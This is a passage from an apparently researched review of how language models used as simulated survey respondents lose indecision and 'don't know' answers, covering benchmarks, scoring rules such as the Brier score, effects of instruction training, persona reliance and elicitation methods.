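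Another experiment in the kidney study came closest to simulating a respondent. It showed eight models 20 of a person's decisions and asked them to make the next 20 as that person would. When coin flips were allowed, the examples raised accuracy by only about one percentage point on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained seven points, to 54 percent, while DeepSeek-V3 lost five. A simple decision tree trained on the same 20 decisions got 71 percent right, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

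Adding randomness inside a model is another way to make it less certain. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2026) tested this with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network while the model answers. This brought the models' moral choices closer to people's. But a model that splits its answers between two patients still chooses one each time rather than declining to choose.

### A lottery as a moral position

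Newer models can show the opposite pattern. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, three of the four researchers behind the kidney study, tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In their scenario, the two patients are alike except that one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking that may have contributed to the illness. The kidney can go to either patient, or the choice can be random.

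Among people, 68 percent gave the kidney to the patient without that history, 3 percent gave it to the other patient and about 29 percent left it to chance. Most models left it to chance nearly every time. Models using step-by-step reasoning picked the patient without the history in 9 percent of answers, and the others did so in 25 percent. Each model was told to answer as a participant in the study but was given no personal details.

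The models' random choices reflect a view about fairness rather than indecision in the ordinary sense. On a seven-point scale, the models' agreement that it would be unfair to decide based on the patient's behavior averaged 5.6, compared with 3.9 for people. Hosseini and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning. In most cases where a model held the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, it acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside for fairness. Such a model has a definite view that both patients deserve an equal chance. Some of the people who flipped coins for McElfresh and colleagues may have held the same view, while others may have wanted to avoid responsibility for a hard decision, and the two motives can't be distinguished from the coin-flip rate.

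Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to their scenario, where the patients differ only in a way that models refuse to act on. Rewording the random option as "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" did not change the result. But most of the models were also newer, which may explain part of the contrast. In a simulated public, the two results are errors in opposite directions, so, as with turnout, no fixed correction would work for both.

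### Characters who are torn

A simulated respondent has to express someone else's hesitation, and Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *CLASH*. They collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and politics, and wrote descriptions of characters with different values. The model judged whether a character would find an action acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "ambiguous".

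Some characters care equally about both sides of the dilemma, so the correct answer is "ambiguous". Others are drawn to both sides but prioritize one, so the correct answer is "yes" or "no". The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 14 models. Random guessing would get 33 percent.

| Model | Character is torn | Character leans one way |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 123B | 63 | 85 |
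| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 95 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12 | 97 |

The descriptions were clear to people, as three students who did not know the intended answers agreed with one another almost perfectly. Models that reason step by step generally did better on characters who lean one way and worse on those who are torn, though Claude 4 Sonnet was an exception. In one case, Qwen3-32B answered "no" after reasoning that a character might refuse to debit a customer's account without consent, or might see it as a necessary evil to save a colleague's job.

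Lee and colleagues also found that models did worse overall when the question put them in the character's place than when it asked about the character from outside. Simulated respondents usually answer in the first person. They also have less information, since a persona that lists age, education and party doesn't indicate that the person is torn. However, *CLASH* tests whether a model recognizes indecision in a description, not whether it can estimate how many people in a population are undecided.

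Part of the difficulty may be that models fill in missing information instead of treating the question as open. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the available information did not settle a question about preferences, models made predictable assumptions, such as completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. Giving them an explicit way to express uncertainty solved the problem only in some settings.

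### Other ways of not choosing

Many tests of moral judgment don't allow for hesitation. The prompt in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), a study of how 11 models allocate medical resources, requires them to choose A or B. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), models sometimes refused or gave no valid decision, and the researchers asked again. Many of these failures were formatting mistakes, and small changes to the prompt had a fairly large effect on how often models answered, so refusals may not indicate indecision.

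When models can answer freely, they sometimes avoid the dilemma in other ways. *D2VBench* (2026), a set of everyday value conflicts, examined 100 replies that matched none of the listed options. In 62, the model passed the problem to formal channels, such as the police or the courts. The other 38 offered moral principles with little practical advice. A person who says "let a judge decide" may be undecided or may firmly believe that a judge should decide, and the same words from a model are just as hard to classify.

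Offering a compromise can also draw answers away from both sides. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) reports that when two-option dilemmas were expanded to four options, including compromises, both people and most models chose the compromises most often. But a compromise, like a midpoint, is still a position, so a model could match people on these dilemmas and still never leave the kidney decision to a coin flip.

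## Do the usual accuracy tests notice missing indecision?

The usual accuracy tests often can't detect missing indecision, because researchers remove the don't-know answers before they calculate a score. Suppose 100 people answer a question about a new transit tax: 42 favor it, 28 oppose it and 30 are unsure. A model simulates the same 100 people and produces 60 in favor, 40 opposed and nobody unsure. Once the 30 unsure people are removed, the real answers also split 60% to 40%, so the model appears to match them exactly.

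The simplest measure of the problem is the difference in opinionation, which here is 100 − 70 = 30 percentage points. Another measure, the total variation distance, compares all the answers at once:

total variation distance = ½ × the sum of the gaps between real and simulated shares, ignoring signs

The distance here is ½ × (18 + 12 + 30) = 30 points, so 30 of the 100 simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real topline. If an analyst drops the unsure respondents and recalculates, the real split also becomes 60 to 40, as in the minimum-wage polls, so the distance falls to zero and the simulation looks perfect.

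The recalculated figure is a reasonable way to check whether the model gets the balance right among people who have a view. But no score based on the recalculated percentages can show that the model made up the other 30 opinions.

### What the benchmarks do with don't-know answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a benchmark of 1,498 questions from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. The researchers include "Refused" in the prompt when the question lists it, and they record the probability the model gives to each answer. They then leave "Refused" out of both the human and the simulated distributions, because their score measures how far answers would have to move along a scale, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", for the two distributions to match, and a refusal has no place on that scale.

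They compare refusals separately and find that all nine models rarely refused. The rate was as low as 1 to 2 percent for models trained with human feedback, although that training encourages them not to take sides on contentious issues. But this comparison doesn't affect the main score, which would be the same for a model that never refused and one that refused as often as people do. The dropped answers probably include some real uncertainty, because on many of Pew's web questions a person who is unsure can only leave the question blank.

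OpinionQA keeps answers such as "neither" and "about the same" when they come last on the list, but places them in the middle of the scale, so a model that never gives them loses little. Suppose 25 people favor a policy, 25 oppose it and 50 choose "neither", while a model's simulation has 50 in favor and 50 opposed. Half the simulated answers are wrong, but each is only half a step from where it should be. Under the benchmark's formula, the model scores 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.875 out of 1. None of the nine real models scored that high against any ideological or income group.

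Reading answers from a model's probabilities can also discard uncertainty that the model expresses in its own words. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the same procedure, keeping only the probabilities of the listed letters and rescaling them to total 100 percent. If a model gave 30 percent to A, 20 percent to B and 50 percent to words that might begin a reply such as "I'm not sure", the recorded result would be 60 percent for A and 40 percent for B.

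The nearly even spread of answers they found can also mislead, because a model that answers this way will seem to best represent whichever group's answers are most even. If "don't know" is one of three options, a model that picks at random will choose it a third of the time. On Verasight's zoning question, where 29 percent of people were unsure, random answers would have come within 5 points of the real don't-know share.

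GlobalOpinionQA treats these answers less uniformly. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled its 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Some of their example questions list "Don't know", and one lists "DK/Refused", which merges two kinds of nonresponse. Their similarity score covers all the listed options, so "don't know" should count like any other answer where it appears. But each country's score is an average over many questions, so readers can't tell from it whether a model matched the don't-know share on any of them.

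Another of their examples, on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, has no don't-know option. The model gave 67 percent to "depends on the situation". In its written reply, it chose that answer and added that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgments. The benchmark records this as a substantive answer. The model was less cautious when the researchers asked how someone from Russia would respond. It gave 74 percent to "morally unacceptable", which about 31 percent of Russians had chosen.

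In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested two Claude and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey. None of the answer lists includes "don't know", although three include "depends". Chen, Zhu and Zheng don't explain what happened to people who said they didn't know. The 91,774 people from the World Values Survey could have given 1,468,384 answers to the 16 questions, but the benchmark contains 1,426,473. The missing 3 percent probably include don't-know answers and refusals, along with questions that some countries didn't ask.

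Before the test, Chen and colleagues also removed everyone who was missing any of the details used in the persona. For the American survey, these details include political views and party, so this probably excluded people who couldn't place themselves politically, who are also the most likely to be unsure about policy.

The main scores also exclude the models' own failures to answer. When asked for probabilities, Llama 3.1 8B gave unusable replies to 57 percent of the American questions. Its accuracy was 51 percent on the usable replies and 22 percent when Chen and colleagues counted the unusable ones as wrong. As in the German election simulation, unusable replies can't simply be counted as "don't know".

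SimBench is another 2026 benchmark of simulated human behavior. Before using it as evidence about indecision, readers should check whether the models could choose "don't know" and whether the human percentages include that answer.

### The right number of unsure people, but the wrong ones

Even a simulation that keeps the don't-know answers can give them to the wrong people. Suppose a second model simulates the transit-tax poll and gets the topline exactly right, with 42 in favor, 28 opposed and 30 unsure. The difference in opinionation and the total variation distance are both zero. But the model picked the 30 unsure people at random, so each person had a 30 percent chance of being chosen. On average, only 9 of the 30 people who are really unsure have a simulated counterpart who is unsure too.

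| | Simulated as unsure | Simulated with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Really unsure (30 people) | 9 | 21 |
| Really has an opinion (70 people) | 21 | 49 |

This model is right about whether a person has an opinion in 9 + 49 = 58 cases out of 100. The first model, which never produced an unsure respondent, is right in 70. Judging models by the percentage of correct answers would therefore favor the one with no indecision. Verasight's first prompt similarly favored answers without indecision, because it asked for each persona's most likely answer.

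A proper scoring rule avoids this. It grades a stated probability instead of a single guess, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule, and for "unsure" it works like this:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of being unsure − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the person is unsure and 0 if she isn't. Lower scores are better. If a model gives someone a 20 percent chance of being unsure, her score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if she is unsure and 0.2² = 0.04 if she has an opinion.

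Now suppose half of the 100 people follow politics closely, and only 5 of those 50 are unsure about the tax, compared with 25 of the other 50. The third column shows how many of the 30 unsure people a simulation would identify, on average, if it drew one answer per person from the stated probabilities.

| Forecast | Total unsure | Unsure people identified | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is unsure | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
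| 30 random people are certainly unsure | 30 | 9 | 0.42 |
| Everyone has a 30 percent chance | 30 | 9 | 0.21 |
| 10 percent for those who follow politics, 50 percent for the rest | 30 | 13 | 0.17 |

The last three forecasts give the same total, but their Brier scores differ. Even the best one identifies only 13 of the 30, because political interest doesn't fully determine who is unsure. A model's hit rate therefore has to be compared with what someone could achieve using the same information, since a low rate alone doesn't prove the model is bad.

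Another proper scoring rule, the log score, penalizes models more heavily for ruling out indecision. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the real answer, so a single unsure person makes the penalty infinite if the model gave "don't know" no chance. In their audit of decision models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė keep this score finite by blending 1 percent of an even spread across the answers into every forecast. With three possible answers, a zero would become a third of a percent, and the penalty for each unsure person would be 5.7, compared with 1.2 if the model had given "don't know" a 30 percent chance. The log score can't detect missing indecision if the researcher has already deleted the unsure people from the data.

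### How well simulated respondents match real ones

Chen and colleagues compared the models with a "demographic lookup", which predicts the most common answer among other real people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the best model tied with the lookup at 59 percent correct, while a logistic regression got 62 percent. On the World Values Survey, the models got between 17 and 25 percent right when they gave a single answer, and the lookup got 39 percent. The models also had worse Brier scores than the lookup on both surveys.

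The overall distributions looked much better. When the models stated probabilities for the American questions, the average gap between their distribution and the human one was 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A user who checked only the totals would have thought the simulation nearly perfect, although it predicted individuals no better than a table of past answers.

Individual answers can also combine into people who don't exist. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treat each respondent as a list of 100 answers. Within groups of people who share demographic traits, they find the simulated respondent most similar to each real person, and compare that distance with the distance to the most similar other real person:

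coverage gap = distance to the nearest simulated respondent ÷ distance to the nearest other person

They used the 95th percentile of each distance to focus on people whom the simulation represents poorly. A value of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another sample of people would. They tested six models on the US part of the World Values Survey and on the ANES.

| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
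|---|---|---|
| Another sample of people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The independent draws method creates each artificial person by picking every answer separately from the real percentages, so that person's answers need not fit together. All six models did worse than this method in the main test. The Gaussian copula, a statistical method that also preserves how answers to pairs of questions are related, did better than independent draws.

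These methods had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the real answers of the people they were meant to reproduce. Fitting them to other people's answers hardly changed the ranking, though it left one language model level with the independent draws on the ANES. The language models gained more from seeing all their earlier answers instead of up to three. They then clearly beat the independent draws in two of the 12 combinations of model and survey. No model beat the copula in any of Kumagae and Kaneko's tests.

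Their test only partly accounts for nonresponse. On rating scales, which make up about 30 of the 100 questions in each survey, the prompt gives the model a code for indecision, but the distance calculation treats that code as missing and skips the question. If a real person says "don't know" and her simulated counterpart gives a strong opinion, the disagreement adds nothing to the distance between them. However, the calculation does count "hard to say" as an ordinary answer on the nine World Values Survey questions that list it.

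People left 1.1 percent of their answers missing on the World Values Survey and 6.0 percent on the ANES, while simulated respondents rarely left any. To test whether this difference distorted the results, Kumagae and Kaneko removed the answers from each simulated respondent that a randomly chosen real person in the same demographic group had left missing. The models' coverage gaps shrank by up to 0.014 on the World Values Survey and by 0.03 to 0.05 on the ANES, but all six models still did worse than the independent draws. Missing answers therefore explain some, but not most, of the difference between models and people on the ANES. This method has the same weakness as picking the 30 unsure people at random, because the missing answers have no connection to the simulated person's other answers.

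Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė applied a proper scoring rule to individual answers on their Lithuanian workplace survey. They compared the probabilities that 14 decision models gave for 100 employees' answers with a simple forecast that used the answer frequencies of 163 other employees for everyone. All 14 models scored 6 to 55 percent worse than the simple forecast.

The models' task was also close to impossible. A regression that used the same profile details and the other employees' answers improved on the plain frequencies by only 1.0 percent, so details such as age, education and job are little help in predicting how a person will answer these questions. The test does not cover nonresponse, because every question offers only five or seven scale points. Indecision may be easier to predict than attitudes to work, because it varies strongly with education on some topics, but neither study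 measured this.

### A small test that would detect the problem

Researchers could look for missing indecision with data that many surveys already contain. They would first give the model the same answer options that people saw, with any "not sure" option in the same position. If people could skip a question or had to volunteer "don't know", the simulation should allow those responses without listing them as ordinary options. Researchers should then keep don't-know answers, refusals and skips in the totals, and count malformed replies from the model separately.

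Researchers have to report the don't-know rate for each question, because an average can hide large errors. In Verasight's first poll, 3 percent of people were unsure about Trump and 29 percent about zoning. A model that produced 16 percent on both would match the average but be wrong by 13 points on each question.

A simulation can also get the total right but miss differences between groups. Checking for those differences requires enough unsure people. Chen and colleagues simulated about 100 respondents per question, which would leave only three unsure people on a topic like presidential approval. The zoning question, with about 435 unsure people out of 1,500, would have enough. Even there, a group of 150 people with a 30 percent don't-know rate has a margin of error of about 7 points.

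Finally, researchers should compare the model with a simple baseline. They can use half of the human sample to calculate how often people with a given level of education and political interest say "don't know" to each question. Where a group is too small, they can use a broader one, as Chen and colleagues do when fewer than 20 people share a set of traits. The baseline and the model then each give a probability of "don't know" for every person in the other half, and the Brier score shows which forecasts better. If the baseline does, the model adds nothing to what the survey already showed about who is unsure, even if its overall share of "don't know" answers is exactly right.

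## Why do simulated respondents so often have an opinion?

Several causes, possibly acting together, could remove don't-know answers from a simulated public. The best-supported one is simple: each simulated respondent gives only the most likely answer for its persona, so less common answers disappear. Models also rely too heavily on the persona, give less varied answers after training to follow instructions, and use knowledge that the person they play wouldn't have. Researchers have measured all of these tendencies, but mostly on questions without a don't-know option, so their link to indecision is an inference. Models may also learn from text containing too few undecided people, but this is still a conjecture.

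### When everyone gives the likeliest answer

Don't-know answers can vanish even if a model estimates every respondent's probabilities correctly. Suppose each persona has a 43 percent chance of wanting to keep zoning rules unchanged, a 28 percent chance of wanting to limit them and a 29 percent chance of saying "don't know", the overall split among people in Verasight's first poll. If the model drew each answer at random in those proportions, 1,500 personas would give about 435 don't-know answers. If it always gave the most likely answer, as Verasight's prompt asked, all 1,500 would say "keep", and opinionation would rise from 71 to 100 percent.

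Real personas differ, so the same rule can produce too many don't-know answers. In this invented example, half the public follows politics and half doesn't.

| Group | Keep | Limit | Don't know | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows politics | 50% | 40% | 10% | Keep |
| Doesn't follow politics | 36% | 16% | 48% | Don't know |
| Whole public | 43% | 28% | 29% | – |
| Simulated public | 50% | 0% | 50% | – |

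Half of the simulated respondents are now unsure, and none want to limit the rules. "Don't know" disappears completely only when it isn't any persona's most likely answer.

The rule still doesn't explain why Verasight's simulation put the wrong side ahead. Correct estimates could have made "limit" the most likely answer for 59 percent of the personas only if opinion were distributed very oddly. For example, those personas might favor "limit" at 34 percent against 33 for each of the other answers, while the rest strongly preferred "keep". It is much more plausible that the model misjudged what people wanted. In that case, drawing answers at random would bring back some don't-know answers but could easily leave the wrong side ahead.

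Rewording the prompt may not be enough to get random draws. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* gave GPT-4o three options with target shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent and asked it 200 times for a single draw. The model picked the first option 98 percent of the time. In another test, personas answered Pew questions 50 times each, and 57 percent of persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Raising the model's randomness setting couldn't fix this. On some targets, restoring a 70 to 30 split would have required a setting of about 17, and the maximum is 2.

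Some answers can disappear from a panel entirely in this way. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, tested this on questions that let people choose several answers. The panels had up to 500 personas, each described by only four characteristics, such as age and education. The main comparison counted each answer once per model, giving 128 answer-model pairs. In 66 of these pairs, no simulated respondent chose the answer. The table gives examples.

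| Answer | People who chose it | Models with nobody choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, as an important issue (Germany) | 23% | 2 of 3 |
| Visited an emergency room (US) | 22% | 2 of 5 |
| Government debt, as an important issue (Germany) | 12% | 3 of 3 |
| Was the victim of a crime (US) | 4% | 5 of 5 |
| Got married (US) | 4% | 5 of 5 |

When people can tick several boxes, each box is a separate yes-or-no choice. A model that always gives the likelier response will leave a box empty unless some persona is more than 50 percent likely to tick it. That would explain how emergency room visits by a fifth of the public could be missing from the simulated answers. Doudkin's prompt told the models to answer with what was "typical and plausible" for such a person, but in a further test, just as many answers went unused when the prompt omitted that phrase or asked for one randomly drawn person.

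When the models instead gave a probability for each answer, none of the 128 places was empty. That was almost guaranteed, because any probability above zero counts. The probabilities could still be badly wrong. On the German question, people could name at most two issues and named 1.9 on average, but the probabilities from two of the three models added up to more than six issues per person.

Doudkin counted only substantive answers, so the study shows how uncommon answers disappear but doesn't test "don't know." The most direct test would be to ask the model for probabilities without hinting at how common indecision is. If the "don't know" share were still near zero, choosing the most likely answer couldn't be the main cause. Verasight's later system asked for probabilities, but its prompt gave the expected range for "don't know," so it wasn't such a test.

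### When the persona settles the answer

A simulated respondent may also have an opinion because the persona suggests one. *Answering the persona, not the person* gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey. Each description listed 31 characteristics, including 21 personal values, such as how much the person valued following rules or caring for nature. The researchers measured how well those characteristics predicted the answers to 15 other questions. The table sets the total variation in people's answers at 100.

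| Source of answers | Variation the persona predicts | Remaining variation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 47 | 15 |

Most of the variation in people's answers comes from things the persona leaves out, including personal history, current mood and mistakes in answering. The persona would usually also leave out whether someone has ever thought about the issue. Simulated answers contain much less variation beyond what the persona explains, and asking GPT-5-mini the same questions again added only about 12 percent of the amount found in people.

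The models relied most on characteristics that resembled the question. When the question was how responsible people felt for reducing climate change, the importance they placed on caring for nature accounted for 62 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, but only 25 percent in people's answers. A woman who values nature might have no view on a carbon tax, but a model that infers her view from her values would still give her one.

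Both models also exaggerated people's interest in politics. Among the real respondents, 20 percent said they were not at all interested, compared with 0.1 percent of the simulated ones.

In a further experiment, the researchers hid the three characteristics that had most affected GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. On average, the share of the most popular answer rose from 45 to 55 percent, although answers became more varied on some questions, including the one about political interest. Deleting the characteristics or marking them "not recorded" produced similar results. The model relied on the remaining information, and its answers did not indicate that anything was missing. But the prompt required one of the listed answers, which did not include "don't know", so the experiment can't show whether the model would have used that option.

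*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, December 2025) seems to point the other way, because it found that the persona often made too little difference. It tested three models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 16 questions from the World Values Survey. For each characteristic of a person, such as sex or education, a model wrote five short claims about the question, then summarized them and used the summaries to answer as that person. On half of the questions, the claims took the same side whatever the characteristics were. For example, they were always in favor of the government having the right to keep people under video surveillance in public places.

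The two findings are compatible if a model uses the persona when it contains an obvious clue and otherwise gives a standard answer. Either way, the simulated respondent has a view. Yu and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings fixed these views, but they did not compare their models with versions without that training.

Much longer personas don't remove the problem. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 studies of digital twins, in which a model simulated individual people using their earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. They were also closer to what the model said without those earlier answers than to what the people themselves said. On average, a twin's answer differed from the person's by 25 percent of the scale, from the model's answer based only on demographic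 details by 13 percent, and from its answer with no personal information by 18 percent.

Researchers could test whether personas remove indecision by asking a model the same questions with and without a persona, offering a "don't know" option each time. If "don't know" is just as rare without a persona, something else must be removing the indecision.

### What instruction training changes

AI companies train their models to be helpful and follow instructions, and "I don't know" can look like a failure to do either. If this training rewards definite answers, it should make non-answers rarer. Researchers can test this by comparing a model that has had this training with its base model, which has not.

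Comparisons of this kind show that instruction training makes answers less varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* asked three pairs of models to draw from stated distributions. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three other pairs answer 59 of Pew's questions about the economy as members of the public. The table gives the total variation distance from the target in percentage points.

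| Model | Target | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stated distributions | 19 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | Stated distributions | 20 | 45 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Stated distributions | 20 | 54 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Pew respondents | 25 | 37 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Pew respondents | 26 | 46 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Pew respondents | 27 | 43 |

Every base model came closer to its target than the trained version did, but that doesn't make base models good simulators. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options would have scored 27 on the Pew questions, about the same as the base models. The base models did better than an even spread on a measure that treats a near miss as a smaller error than a distant one.

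The change seems to come from instruction training rather than from additional training in general. In Olmo 2, a model whose developers released every stage of its training, the distance from the stated distributions grew from 24 points in the base model to 32, 41 and 44 after three successive stages of instruction training. Qwen's developers also trained a version of its base model on a huge amount of additional text, without instructions, to improve its programming. That version's distance was 17 points, slightly less than the original base model's 20.

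Less variety is sometimes an advantage. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 pairs of models on questions from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys and moral dilemmas. It scored human disagreement from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when answers split evenly. Instruction training raised accuracy by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and above about 0.8 the training made the simulations worse. If we count "don't know" as an answer, the zoning question scores 0.98, well inside the range where the training hurts.

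However, Hu and colleagues read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the trained models to state percentages, so some of the difference between the two could come from the method.

There is much less evidence about non-answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues removed refusals from the human data before making their comparison. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) also excludes don't-know answers and refusals, and it leaves an explicit option to abstain for future work. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that base models gave many more invalid responses than trained ones. This doesn't necessarily show that training removes hesitation, because an invalid response may simply mean that a base model ignored the request to reply with a number.

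Another hint comes from 2023 experiments by Tjuatja and colleagues, in which base models reacted to an added don't-know option in a more humanlike way than most models trained with human feedback did.

Instruction training can also create non-answers. Companies teach models to stay out of political disputes, and GPT-4o sometimes refused to vote in mock elections. A trained model may also leave a question blank when the format allows it. In one of Doudkin's side tests, GPT-4o-mini returned an empty list for 131 of 324 personas on a question about political activity on social media, even though "none of the above" was one of the answers. Some of those personas may have had nothing to report, so the blanks may not reflect indecision. Still, the same model never said "don't know" about zoning, where the format was different.

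A fair test would give a base model and its instruction-trained version the same questions with the same don't-know option, and count garbled replies separately. If both versions chose "don't know" equally often, instruction training wouldn't explain why simulated respondents so often have an opinion, however much it reduces variety elsewhere.

### When the model knows too much

A model may have learned a lot about an issue that the person it plays has never heard of. An early sign of this problem came from questions with right answers. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) simulated a study in which people estimate quantities such as the number of bones in an adult's body. Human estimates vary widely. With the most advanced models, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, including the melting point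 of aluminum (660 degrees Celsius). Aher and colleagues called this a hyper-accuracy distortion.

Their personas consisted of a title and a surname, so nothing in them indicated that Ms. Olson wasn't an engineer. But the digital twins of Peng and colleagues were based on far more information, including each person's results on 85 cognitive test questions. The twins still tended to show perfect knowledge in the two studies that asked factual questions, one of which covered fees and surcharges.

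Aher and colleagues suggested that training models to be truthful might cause the distortion, because the earlier models they tested didn't show it. That may not be the whole explanation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that base models also struggle to set aside knowledge a persona wouldn't have. They reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them.

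Telling a model that a person has never heard of something only partly keeps the model's own knowledge out of the simulated answers. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired obscure but real items with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk, a fiber supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". The prompt stated that the persona had never heard of the item. Two models were asked whether the persona knew the real items, and none of the 96 answers from each model claimed that it did. But across five models, simulated respondents rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than the invented ones on a seven-point scale. Real household chemicals with documented hazards scored 0.57 points lower than their invented partners. The models' knowledge of the real items seems to have influenced the ratings even though the personas denied knowing them.

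Lee and colleagues, of the AI company Dalpha, had no human ratings for comparison, and the names weren't perfectly matched. A person who had heard of neither product might also prefer a "husk" to a "humb".

Their study also weakens the link between knowledge and opinions, because the model rated invented products about which it could have had no facts. In one version of the test, personas with little knowledge gave these products an average rating of 3.4 out of 7. People also judge things that don't exist, as the German survey on invented organizations showed, but most declined to judge the more obscure names when they could say "don't know".

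To test whether excess knowledge explains why simulated respondents have so many opinions, researchers could describe newly invented bills to them and to people, and offer both groups a don't-know option. If the simulated respondents took sides on the invented bills as readily as on obscure real ones, excess knowledge couldn't be the explanation. The bills would have to be new because a model's training data may already identify the Public Affairs Act of 1975 as fictitious.

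### What undecided people don't write

Language models learn mostly from text that people chose to write. Someone who cares about zoning may post about it dozens of times, while someone who has never thought about it posts nothing. A model that learns how women in Ohio talk about zoning would therefore learn from the women who had something to say, which is similar to polling only volunteers.

This is plausible, but the support for it is indirect. Aher and colleagues warn that simulations may reflect the people who write the training text instead of the population, and note that white men are greatly overrepresented among Wikipedia's contributors. Their warning is about which groups write the text and doesn't address how many people in those groups are undecided.

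Training text also contains published polls with don't-know percentages, so a model could learn how common indecision is without reading anything by undecided people. Models retain information about the range of opinion that their individual answers don't show. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that, on 100 Pew questions, the combined answers of simulated personas differed from the human results by 46 percentage points, measured as total variation distance. The error was 22 points when the same model estimated the whole distribution in a single reply. These questions used five-point scales, and the study gives no separate figure for "don't know".

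If a model, asked directly, could accurately estimate what share of people would answer "don't know" to new questions, a shortage of undecided writers in its training text probably wouldn't explain why that answer is missing from its simulations. Proving that the training text is responsible would take a more expensive experiment, in which researchers train otherwise identical models on text with more or fewer expressions of indecision and compare how often the simulated respondents say "don't know."

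## Can prompting or training bring indecision back?

The easiest way to recover don't-know answers is to change the elicitation method, because the same estimate can produce very different poll results. Suppose a model playing the 58-year-old woman from Ohio is asked Verasight's zoning question. It correctly estimates a 43 percent chance that she wants to keep the rules, a 28 percent chance that she wants to limit them and a 29 percent chance that she doesn't know.

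| Elicitation method | What the researcher does | What she adds to the don't-know total |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen option | Asks for her most likely answer and gets "keep" | 0 |
| Repeated samples | Asks 100 times and counts the replies, about 29 of which are "don't know" | 0.29 of a person |
| Token probabilities | Reads off the probability the model gives each option as the next piece of text | 0.29 of a person |
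| Stated probabilities | Asks the model to write a percentage for each option | 0.29 of a person |

The example assumes an ideal model, so only the single choice loses her indecision. Real models trained to follow instructions often give the same reply every time, so repeated sampling may recover very little of it.

### Comparing the elicitation methods

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of getting an answer, using 32 million simulated answers from ten open models and four surveys about politics in the United States and Germany. The table compares two methods on vote choice with the popular method of reading the probabilities of the model's first token. A higher F1 means the answers match individual people better. The group error is the total variation distance, so a negative change is an improvement. "n.s." marks differences too small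 to distinguish from zero.

| Survey | One chosen option: F1 | Stated probabilities: F1 | One chosen option: group error | Stated probabilities: group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 2016 | +0.15 | +0.12 | +5 points (n.s.) | −3 points (n.s.) |
| Germany 2017 | +0.24 | +0.23 | −17 points | −22 points |
| Germany 2025 | +0.22 | +0.22 | −29 points | −30 points |

Asking the model for a single choice matched individuals slightly better, but asking it to state probabilities matched groups better and gave the best Brier scores. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities, which depended heavily on the order and labeling of the options. Letting the model reason before answering did not reliably help, although it did in Verasight's THESEUS system.

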